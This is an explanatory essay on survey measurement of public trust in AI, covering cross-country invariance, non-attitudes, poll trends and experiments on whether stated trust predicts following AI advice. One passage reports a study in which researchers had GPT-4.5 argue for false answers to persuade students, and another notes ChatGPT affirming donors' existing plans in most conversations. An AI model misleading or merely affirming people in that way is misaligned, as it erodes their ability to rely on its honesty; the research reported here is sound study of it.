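Trust-in-AI scales have passed only part of this test. Sun and colleagues found configural and metric invariance for their scale in China and the United States, but the intercepts of some items differed. Researchers can still compare the countries' averages if they allow for those items, but more cautiously. The scale passed the test when comparing men and women, who reported similar levels of trust. Both national samples came from online panels, and two-thirds of the Chinese respondents were women, so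 the results may not hold for the countries' general populations.

Gillespie and colleagues report that their scales were reliable but report no test of invariance. A scale can be highly reliable in every country and still have different intercepts. Testing invariance across 47 countries is difficult but feasible. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) examined a scale of trust in scientists across 56 countries and regions, using a method that identifies which items work differently and where. Researchers could do the same with the Melbourne data.

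### Which country comparisons survive

The largest differences are probably real, at least among people who join online panels. Nigeria and Finland are 2.1 points apart on a seven-point scale. Sampling, translation and answering habits would together have to shift the average answer by about two points on the scale to produce that gap if both countries trusted AI equally.

The gap between emerging and advanced economies is less certain. It is only about two-thirds of a point on the same scale, and a combination of biases could plausibly produce it. Some advanced economies, such as Norway, Spain and Singapore, also score higher than emerging ones such as Poland, Chile and Colombia. A cautious writer could report that online respondents in emerging economies expressed more trust on average, but shouldn't present 57% as the share of all adults there.

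Small differences in rank mean little. Fifteen of the 47 countries have averages between 3.6 and 3.8. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.13 between two samples of 1,000.

Comparisons within a country are more reliable, because the language and answering habits stay much the same. These include comparisons between applications, such as healthcare AI's lead over other uses in 42 countries, and comparisons over time. Between 2022 and 2024, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.6 in Germany and from 4.0 to 3.3 in Japan, while it stayed at 4.1 in South Korea. Those declines are better evidence about German and Japanese opinion than either country's rank, although Gillespie and colleagues interviewed different people each time.

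## Whether the answers are stable attitudes

Even a clear question put to a good sample can produce non-attitudes, which are answers that respondents make up on the spot. If many respondents do this, a trust figure partly reflects what was on their minds that day. Political scientists have debated the problem since the 1960s, mostly using questions about government policy, and their tests also work for questions about AI.

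### Non-attitudes and the reply to them

Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the prediction for 1960 should have been weaker. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest were answering more or less at random.

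Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that unstable answers were largely caused by vague questions. People with firm views may answer a vague question differently each time because they interpret it differently. After correcting for this kind of error, Achen found that voters' underlying opinions were much more stable than their answers. The same could be true of opinions about AI, since people may picture a different technology each time they are asked.

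John Zaller took a position between the two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold many conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind first. Recent news and earlier questions affect which thoughts come to mind. A person may report more trust in AI after a chatbot has helped with a tax form, and less after reading about a lawyer whose chatbot invented court cases.

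In the early 1980s, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich's firm used a "mushiness index" to measure how firm people's views were. It was based on four extra questions: how much the issue affects people personally, how well informed they feel, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and how likely they are to change their minds. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll included rough equivalents of the first two. 47% of Americans thought AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all, and 53% felt they knew just some or hardly anything about it. Many opinions about AI are therefore probably not very firm.

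Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro accepted much of this but argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that it matters less for a whole population. In a large sample, people who report slightly too much trust offset those who report slightly too little. They examined more than 1,000 policy questions that American pollsters had repeated over several decades. More than half showed no significant change, and when opinion did move, it was usually an understandable response to events.

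### When random answers do not cancel

Errors cancel only if they fall evenly on both sides of the truth, which they often don't when a pollster reports a percentage. If a share s of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, half of them will say yes, so

topline = (1 − s) × p + s/2

where p is the share of the other respondents who say yes. If 30% of people with real views trust AI and 40% of the sample answers at random, the topline will be 0.6 × 30% + 20% = 38%. A larger sample would not correct this.

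Random answers pull every result towards 50%, so they make an unpopular technology look more trusted than it is. They also make changes look smaller. If real trust fell from 30% to 20% in this example, the topline would fall only six points, from 38% to 32%. The topline can also fall when nobody has lost trust. If half of the people who were guessing form real views, and 30% of those new views are trusting, the topline drops from 38% to 34%.

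Published results limit how many people can have answered at random. Quinnipiac's trust question had four answers, so people choosing evenly at random would have put about a quarter of their responses on each. Only 3% of the sample chose "almost all of the time", so no more than about 12% can have answered this way. If 12% did, Quinnipiac's 21% trust figure would be about 17% among everyone else. Random guessing therefore can't explain why trust looks low. But people without a view may instead favor a moderate answer such as "only some of the time", and the totals would not show this.

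The overall percentage can also stay constant while many people change their answers. Suppose 220 people in a sample of 1,000 trust AI. Over the next year, 110 of them stop trusting it and 110 others start. The overall figure is 22% both times, although half of the original group has changed its mind. The correlation between people's first and second answers would be only 0.36.

### Where people admit to having no view

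In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether people and organisations that represent their interests are leading the development of AI. Five percent said yes, 37% said no, and 54% said they didn't know enough about it. In September 2026, nearly everyone gave an answer when Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions differ, and some people had surely formed a view in the meantime, but the contrast suggests that many of the later answers were non-attitudes.

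Pew has found similar uncertainty. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports how people would feel on learning that AI was involved in seven scenarios. Reactions were more negative than positive, but many Americans expressed no opinion. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that large shares were unsure how AI would affect healthcare. Yet 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and 30% were comfortable, so only 10% gave neither answer. People seem surer of how they feel about AI treating patients than of how it will affect healthcare.

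The answers of people who know little about AI skew toward distrust. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 50% of those who felt they knew hardly anything about AI said they could hardly ever trust its information, compared with 13% of those who felt they knew a great deal. This may be real suspicion of something unfamiliar. But "hardly ever" was also the last answer the interviewer read out, and people with no view may have chosen it for that reason.

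### What the trends show

| Measure | Earlier result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac) | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Willing to rely on AI, 17 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
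| Net favourability of AI (Navigator Research) | −9 (September 2026) | +1 (October 2026) |

The change in Quinnipiac's trust figure between 2025 and 2026 is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Quinnipiac published a margin of error of 2.5 points for 2025 and 3.3 for 2026, but only the 2026 margin includes the design effect. Including it for both years gives a margin of about 3.7 points on the change, so trust may have fallen by almost five points or risen by almost three. Quinnipiac called the result "largely unchanged", but some outlets reported a fall, including The Decoder, which used the phrase "trusting it less" in its headline.

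The rise in people expecting more harm than good is much clearer, at 11 points with a margin of error of about 4.5. Part of it came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. But the share expecting more harm also rose among people with an opinion, from 54% to 62%. Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effects without clearly losing trust in its information. They may have been thinking about work, since the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

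The steady trust figure may also hide movement in opposite directions. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time fell from 39% to 25%. Among those who felt they knew hardly anything, it rose from 7% to 12%. The fall slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 12 points, while the rise could be chance. Neither change is strong evidence, because a poll has many subgroups and one will often change by chance.

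Similar questions don't always form a trend. In April 2025, 59% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm to "medical advances". In March 2026, 43% said so about "health care". The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people lost confidence, because they can expect AI to discover new drugs while worrying about how hospitals and insurers will use it.

Pew Research Center found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure has barely moved since 2023. This is the pattern Page and Shapiro describe, in which opinion responds to a major event and then settles. However, concern is still rising among young adults, according to Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

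Trust may have followed a similar path. The nine-point fall that Gillespie and colleagues found is far too large to be chance, because each survey had about 17,000 respondents. Their 2022 survey took place before ChatGPT, so respondents may also have been thinking of a different technology. Trust seems to have been fairly flat since then. In each survey reported in Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it*, between 26% and 35% agreed that software that uses AI is trustworthy, with no upward trend since the end of 2023. Conjointly sells survey tools, and its question encourages people to agree, but a constant bias would not hide a trend.

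Navigator's ten-point swing in a month looks dramatic because net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, has a large margin of error. For one poll, the margin is

margin = 1.96 × √((f + u − (f − u)²) / n)

where f is the favourable share and u the unfavourable share. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin on the change would be about 8 points, or about 10 after typical weighting. The swing may therefore be mostly chance, and it would take another poll or two to find out.

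NORC describes opinions as "firmly held", which is a stronger conclusion than its data allow. The share of Americans who expected AI to make society worse went from 51% in August 2025 to 54% in November, but similar totals three months apart can't show how firmly anyone holds a view. Over the same period, the share rose from 51% to 59% among women and fell from 52% to 49% among men. The change among women is about as large as its margin of error.

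### Interviewing the same people again

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, has collected the kind of data that Converse used. Its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* reports six surveys of the same group of Americans, taken every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. About 1,000 people answered the first survey and 434 the last. Those who used AI rated their trust in their favourite system.

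The codebook, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Database API Reference*, uses Cronbach's alpha to report how consistently people answered related items within each survey. For trust, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.89 in every survey. For a scale of AI's perceived risks and opportunities, it fell from 0.64 in the first survey to 0.39 in the fifth, then rose to 0.48 in the sixth. Alpha doesn't measure whether people gave the same answers from one survey to the next. A person could answer every trust item favourably in September and unfavourably in November without lowering alpha in either survey.

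But alpha does help to show what correlation to expect. The standard correction, which is similar to Achen's, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If nobody's trust changed between two surveys, people's answers about trust should correlate at about 0.87. Answers about risks and opportunities should correlate at only about 0.43 between the fifth and sixth surveys, even if nobody changed their mind. An analyst could therefore mistake a low correlation caused by a poor scale for evidence that the public has no opinions. The scale's low alpha (a measure of how consistently people answer its items) may mean that many people see both large risks and large opportunities.

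The institute has put the data online, and its analysis was still in progress in January 2026. An analyst could apply Converse's test by matching each person's answers across the six surveys and checking whether the correlations weaken as the gap between surveys grows from two months to ten. If they weaken, people's trust is probably changing gradually, but if they are low and stay the same, many people are probably guessing.

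Even a high correlation would not prove that the general public has stable views. *AI Trends_Wave3*, a questionnaire from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, excluded people who neither used AI nor were open to using it, and they may be the most likely to have no settled view. Participants also rated a system they had chosen themselves, which is easier than rating "AI" in general. People who stayed for all six surveys may also be unusually interested in the subject.

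*Socialized to (Dis)trust*, a study of trust in institutions, warns that interviewing the same people repeatedly can itself make their answers more stable. Its conclusions held up when the researchers checked for this effect. Pollsters studying trust in AI could also check for it by adding new people to each survey and comparing their answers with those of the regular participants.

WRKdefined's podcast summary, *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI*, describes a six-survey American study that is probably this one, since its length and size match. Participants' willingness to delegate tasks to AI and share information with it fell over ten months. It fell most for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly steady. Random answers would not produce this pattern, although differences in who dropped out could partly explain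 it.

Some smaller studies have followed trust in a particular system. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists repeatedly rated their trust in a tool that identifies pills. Each rating was close to the one before, so the ratings pass Converse's test, although the correlation weakened as the time between ratings grew. Trust generally rose when the tool was right and fell when it was wrong. But the pharmacists were judging a tool they had just used, which is much easier than judging AI in general.

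*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 52 people chatted with a friendly AI on five consecutive days and, for comparison, kept a journal. Their average trust in chatbots was almost the same after the chats (3.30) as after journaling (3.25), but they rated AI as much more empathetic after the chats (68 versus 52). If people based their trust on whatever came to mind, several days of pleasant conversation should have raised it. But the study is small, and similar averages could hide individual changes.

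### Whether news about AI changes trust

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,491 members of a randomly recruited American panel in March and April 2024. About half, chosen at random, read three short texts about AI: one on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one on software that detects cervical cancer, and one on chatbots that serve as romantic partners. The others read about scientific advances without AI in the same three fields, such as a possible treatment for ovarian cancer. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance.

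| Field | Trust in the AI advance compared with the other advance |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | 0.23 standard deviations lower |
| Dating | 1.22 standard deviations lower |

Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment shows only that people trusted the AI advances less than the other advances. It can't establish their claim that reading about AI "decreases trust", because they didn't measure trust before people read the texts and every participant read about some advance.

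Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because trust can mean different things for the two topics. In the dating texts, one group read about companion chatbots and the other about the role of brain chemicals in love. Trusting a scientific finding means believing it, but someone could believe everything in the text about chatbots and still not trust a chatbot with their feelings.

The experiment is more useful for showing how much trust depends on the subject. The gap was about five times larger for dating than for medicine, so people weren't just applying one general opinion of AI to everything they read. This fits Zaller's theory, since each text brings different thoughts to mind. Fear, excitement, perceived benefit and understanding together accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine. But people rated their trust first, so it may have shaped their other answers.

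If uninformed people were simply reacting to the texts, the gap should have differed among people who already knew a lot about AI. Nikolova and Angrisani found no such difference. But only about 7% of the people who read about AI put themselves in the top two of five levels of awareness, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one.

To find out whether news changes trust in AI, researchers would need to survey a group of people about their trust, give a random half of them the news, and survey everyone again immediately afterward and a month later. The last survey would show whether any change had lasted.

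### Whether people take their views from their party

In Zaller's theory, many people adopt the arguments of political leaders they already support. Recent American polls show signs of this. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By June 2025, the gap had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025).

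The national figure fell only slightly, from 52% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. If the parties are similar in size, a 15-point gap in 2023 means roughly 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats were more concerned. Concern must then have fallen by about ten points among Republicans and risen by about six among Democrats, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the national figure.

Since then, Democrats have become the more worried party on several measures. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

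The timing fits the theory, because the Trump administration has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. But Democrats may also be responding to the policy itself, since a person who wants strict rules for AI has good reason to worry more when the government removes them. To separate the two explanations, a pollster could describe the same AI policy to everyone and tell a random half which party supports it.

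Answers to some questions are bound to change with the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. People who answer that question are judging the administration as well as AI regulation. If the parties swap positions again after a change of president, their answers will have revealed little about attitudes to AI.

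Trust in AI's information has not followed the same pattern. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 21% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats trusted it most or almost all of the time. In March 2026, the figures were 19% and 20%. But in the March poll, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. Party loyalty seems to affect how people feel about AI's role in society much more than whether they trust its information.

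### Which measures behave like attitudes

Converse expected people with real attitudes to give the same answers when asked again and to hold opinions that fit together. NORC found that most people with at least some trust in AI's information thought AI would make society better, compared with about a quarter of those with not much trust and 5% of those with none. Widespread guessing would not produce differences this large, though a passing mood could affect both answers in the same interview.

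Trust in the information AI provides therefore looks more like a stable attitude than most of the other general measures do. Its overall level held steady over a year in which expectations of harm rose sharply, it varies little by party, and it is consistent with people's other views. The pharmacists' ratings suggest that trust in a particular system people have used is probably more stable still. Willingness to rely on AI is harder to classify. It fell a lot between 2022 and 2024, but people with real attitudes could well have changed them after trying ChatGPT or hearing about its mistakes.

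Trust in the leaders of AI companies and confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI look much less like attitudes to AI. Many people say they know little about who leads AI development, and views of regulation changed with the party in power. Pollsters can still report these answers as a current mood, but shouldn't assume the same people would give them again a few months later.

A pollster with a panel could test any of these measures fairly cheaply by asking 500 people the same question again after a month. Most people would have forgotten their first answer by then, and few would have changed their minds unless there had been major news about AI. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.6, the margin of error would be about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish a fairly stable attitude from the very unstable answers that Converse found.

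## Whether stated trust predicts following AI advice in experiments

People can hold a stable attitude and still not act on it. Pollsters rarely see what respondents do with an AI system's answer, but experimenters can give people advice from AI and record whether they follow it. People who report more trust usually follow more of the advice, but the relationship is weak, and it is probably weaker still for the broad questions pollsters ask.

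### How researchers measure reliance

In many experiments, people answer a question, see an AI's answer and then give a final answer. Suppose someone does this for ten true-or-false questions. Their first answer matches the AI's on six, and they switch to the AI's answer on one of the other four. The AI is wrong on three of the ten, and the person's final answer is also wrong on two of those three. In a separate task, the person first guesses that a river is 400 km long, the AI says 500 km, and the person's final answer is 430 km.

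| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of final answers that match the AI's | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Switch rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Weight on advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | (430 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.3 |
| Overreliance | Share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts | 2 of 3, or 67% |

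The agreement rate is the easiest to collect but can be misleading. This person agreed with the AI on seven questions, but on six of them they had reached the same answer alone. The switch rate avoids this problem, but it requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may affect what they do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that participants who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than participants who saw its advice immediately.

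Weight on advice suits numerical estimates. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully, but it is undefined when the advice equals their first estimate. Researchers can measure overreliance only on questions with known answers, and they define it in different ways. Some count every wrong AI answer that the person gives, while others count only cases where the AI's answer differed from the person's first choice. If one of the two wrong answers in the example was also the person's first choice, the second method gives 1 of 2, or 50%.

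The first three measures don't show whether following the advice was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance and argues that trust ratings are a poor guide to it.

### Why a general attitude predicts a specific act poorly

By the 1970s, many psychologists had concluded that attitudes hardly predict behaviour. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in 1977 that researchers had mostly compared general attitudes with specific acts. Any behaviour involves an action, a target, a context and a time. An attitude predicts the behaviour well only if the question measuring it covers the same four elements at the same level of detail. This became known as the compatibility principle.

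In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked American women about their attitudes to birth control and recorded whether they used the pill over the next two years. Pill use correlated at 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 with attitudes to the pill, 0.53 with attitudes to using it, and 0.57 with attitudes to using it in the next two years.

Quinnipiac asks about trust in "the information generated by AI", a broad category, without specifying an action, context or time. An experiment may measure only whether people switch to one chatbot's answer to one physics question. A low correlation between stated trust and that behaviour would not be surprising, even if the poll measures a real attitude.

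The principle also implies that a general attitude should predict a general pattern of behaviour. In an earlier study of religion, Fishbein and Ajzen found that attitudes were poor predictors of single acts, such as saying grace before meals, but good predictors of how many religious acts people performed from a long list. Trust in AI might likewise predict how often people accept AI's answers across many tools over many months. Most experiments last less than an hour and involve one system, so they can't test this.

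### From general trust to trust in one system

Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained. This is the share of people's differences on one measure that goes along with their differences on the other. For example, a correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance.

The best comparison of general and specific measures comes from research on health advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire about trust in health advice from AI. Its trust score correlated at 0.37 with how far people relied on such advice. Wizwand, a website that compiles results from research papers, lists lower correlations for two broader questionnaires, apparently from the same study. Its page *Criterion Validity Analysis on Reliance on AI advice* gives 0.26 for an established scale designed for any automated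 system and 0.09 for a scale of general propensity to trust.

The table adds a study by Spillner and colleagues and *Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), both of which asked participants about a system they had just used. The last column shows the chance that a person with above-average trust follows advice more than the average person does, assuming both measures have a bell-shaped distribution. If trust and following advice were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

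| What the trust questions covered | Correlation with following advice | Variance explained | Chance of following more than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General propensity to trust (Wizwand) | 0.09 | 1% | 53% |
| Automated systems (Wizwand) | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| AI health advice (Kopka and colleagues) | 0.37 | 14% | 62% |
| System just used, student support task (Spillner and colleagues) | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
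| System just used, fact-checking task (Warren and colleagues) | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |

The first three rows fit the compatibility principle, since the correlation rises as the questions get closer to the behaviour. The pattern is less consistent across studies. Spillner and colleagues asked about a specific system but found a correlation of only 0.25.

Spillner and colleagues asked 298 participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades and background of 15 students, along with an AI's prediction of whether each would graduate or drop out, and then made their own prediction. The AI was right in 11 cases. Participants agreed with it 73% of the time and rated their trust at 3.2 out of 5. Trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. Researchers usually expect two measures of the same thing to correlate at 0.5 or even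 0.7, so Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct.

With only 15 decisions per person, the behavioural measure may have been too noisy to reach that standard. If every participant had exactly the same 73% chance of agreeing on each case, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points in their agreement rates, and the actual figure was 12.5 points. Chance probably explains somewhat less of the variation than this suggests, because some cases were easier than others, but no questionnaire can predict the part it does explain. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much as the others, which is better evidence that trust and reliance differ.

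Warren and colleagues had 208 people evaluate eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Participants who reported more trust used its verdicts more often and the underlying evidence less often.

The correlation of 0.43 is uncertain because Warren and colleagues also report that trust and use of the AI's verdicts were negatively correlated within each of the experiment's three groups, at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. They found that the groups differed little in trust or in use of the AI, so these results can't both be right. The scale may have been reversed in one of the analyses, but the 18% is provisional until someone resolves the discrepancy. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so some may have decided that they trusted the AI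 because they had just followed it.

### Asking before the decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this last problem by measuring trust first. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

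The correlations between trust and switching were between 0.80 and 0.95, far higher than in the other studies. But Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the decisions at each trust level before correlating them with trust, which removes most of the variation between people and between decisions. Suppose people switch 30% of the time at trust level 0, rising steadily to 60% at level 10. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if there are equally many decisions at each level, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.19, so trust explains less than 4% of the variance in those decisions.

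The differences in behaviour were still large enough to matter. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Participants also made better decisions when the AI gave supporting explanations only when their trust was low, or reasons for doubt only when it was high. A trust rating of one system a minute before a decision may therefore predict behaviour well, but a poll question about AI is much further removed from any decision.

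### Other reasons for following advice

The kind of trust also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which following a chatbot meant moving away from expert opinion. Of the types of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted whether participants followed it, and their views before the conversation were a much stronger predictor. Questions about whether AI is accurate may therefore predict advice-taking better than questions about whether it is caring or well-intentioned.

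Convenience can also lead people to rely on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted answers from human experts more but relied more on AI, partly because social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts. Interviews can't show how common this is.

Trust and reliance can also change at different speeds. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured the effect on their behaviour, and it found that reliance fell less than trust did. If this is typical, a poll taken after a well-known AI failure could exaggerate how much people's behaviour has changed.

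### An assistant that was wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues describe four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor". The advisor was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, even if it was false.

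The first four discussions gave the advisor a track record. They covered questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In one randomly chosen group, the advisor argued for the correct answer all four times. In a second group it did so twice, and in a third it never did. After each discussion the student answered again and then saw the correct answer.

The fifth discussion, which was the test, covered a question the student had been very unsure about. The advisor always argued against the student's first answer, so the advisor was right for about half of the students. Afterwards, students rated the advisor's reliability by saying how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers.

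| Advisor's record in the first four discussions | Reliability rating, with feedback | Followed on final question, with feedback | Reliability rating, no feedback | Followed on final question, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

Students who had watched the advisor get four out of four wrong rated it at 2.5, yet 61% of them followed its advice on the final question. Some would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's initial confidence. Average confidence on the final questions was 21%, which gives about 40%. The share who followed the advice was therefore about 21 points higher than guessing would explain. This group had only 37 students, so the margin of error on the 61% is about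 16 points.

The low rating and the high rate of following conflict less than they seem to. The rating was about real situations, while students in the experiment risked nothing by switching answers on a question they could barely answer. The advisor was also right for half of them, so following it was not always a mistake. Even so, the rating shows that students had noticed the advisor's poor record, and many still followed its advice.

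Without feedback, students followed the advisor that had always been wrong about as often as the one that had always been right. The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, its final question was one the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer on that question, so every switch was overreliance. With feedback, 67% of students switched if the advisor had previously been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance.

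Feedback strongly affected how well people matched their reliance to the advisor's record. Outside the laboratory, people often ask AI about things they can't easily check, so trust in a poor system may survive many mistakes. People also relied heavily on the advice from the first conversation, and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors, so they did not need to build up trust before following it.

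Jones and colleagues report that trust ratings mostly tracked reliance, so the 61% doesn't show that the ratings are meaningless. In the first experiment, the most reliable advisor got the highest rating and the most followers, and the least reliable got the lowest rating and the fewest followers. In the fourth, which used GPT-5 and 386 people recruited through Prolific, people gave higher ratings to an AI advisor that had always been right than to one that had been right half the time, and they followed it more often on the final question (90% against 55%). Where ratings and behaviour diverged, the ratings were usually more sensitive to differences in accuracy. Students in the second experiment, for example, noticed even without feedback that the accurate advisor had made fewer errors, but they didn't follow it any more often than the others.

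A trust rating is much less useful for predicting how often people will follow advice. When students received feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of them if they were unsure of their own answer, but only 21% if they were nearly certain. Pollsters who ask about trust in AI don't ask how confident people are in their own knowledge, though that may matter as much as trust.

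### More trust in AI advisers, but the same donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a decision with real money and no correct answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. A random third discussed the decision with ChatGPT, a third discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. Both advice groups stated a provisional amount before the conversation. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

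People rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human ones. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which means a random rating of an AI adviser would be higher than a random rating of a human one about 74% of the time. But average donations were £25.80 after advice from AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance.

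Maier and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this result than trust having no effect on behaviour. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans, so people who followed either kind of adviser would have given similar amounts. Someone who planned to give £28 would raise their donation by about £4.40 if they put a weight of 0.5 on the AI's advice, and by £2.60 if they put a weight of 0.3 on it. Even this large difference in reliance would change the average donation by less than £2, while the margin of error on the difference between the two groups was about £5.50.

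The AI also affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amount people provisionally chose to donate very strongly predicted their final donation. If an adviser recommends the amount someone has already chosen, the donation doesn't show whether that person followed the advice.

More importantly, the experiment compares groups, so it doesn't test whether a person's trust predicts their behaviour. If one person followed advice to give £20 more and another followed advice to give £20 less, the average donation would stay the same, even if those two trusted the AI most and everyone else ignored it. To test whether trust predicts behaviour in individuals, researchers would have to compare each person's trust rating with how far they moved towards the amount their adviser suggested.

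The same distinction applies to most of the results from Jones and colleagues. The students' ratings and behaviour both varied with the advisor's record, but this doesn't show that the students who rated an advisor higher were more likely to follow its advice.

### Whether asking about trust changes reliance

Asking people whether they trust AI could change how willing they are to follow its advice, so an experiment that asks first may partly measure the effect of the question. Psychologists call such a change in behaviour the question-behaviour effect. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that students were more likely to vote after being asked to predict whether they would. A larger experiment by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich in 2003 found no such effect.

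Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering questions about trust changes how people respond to AI advice. They had 149 people judge patterns in pictures of simple shapes, with recommendations from an AI. Some filled in a trust questionnaire before the first block of pictures and others before the second, and the questionnaire was either short or long. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how quickly they worked.

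A sample of 149 can reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation between the two timings, so a small effect remains possible. But there is no good reason yet to think that asking about trust distorts reliance much. Schrills and colleagues also found notably low correlations between trust and reliance. Reliance depended more on how reliable the researchers had said the AI was.

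### What a poll would need to add

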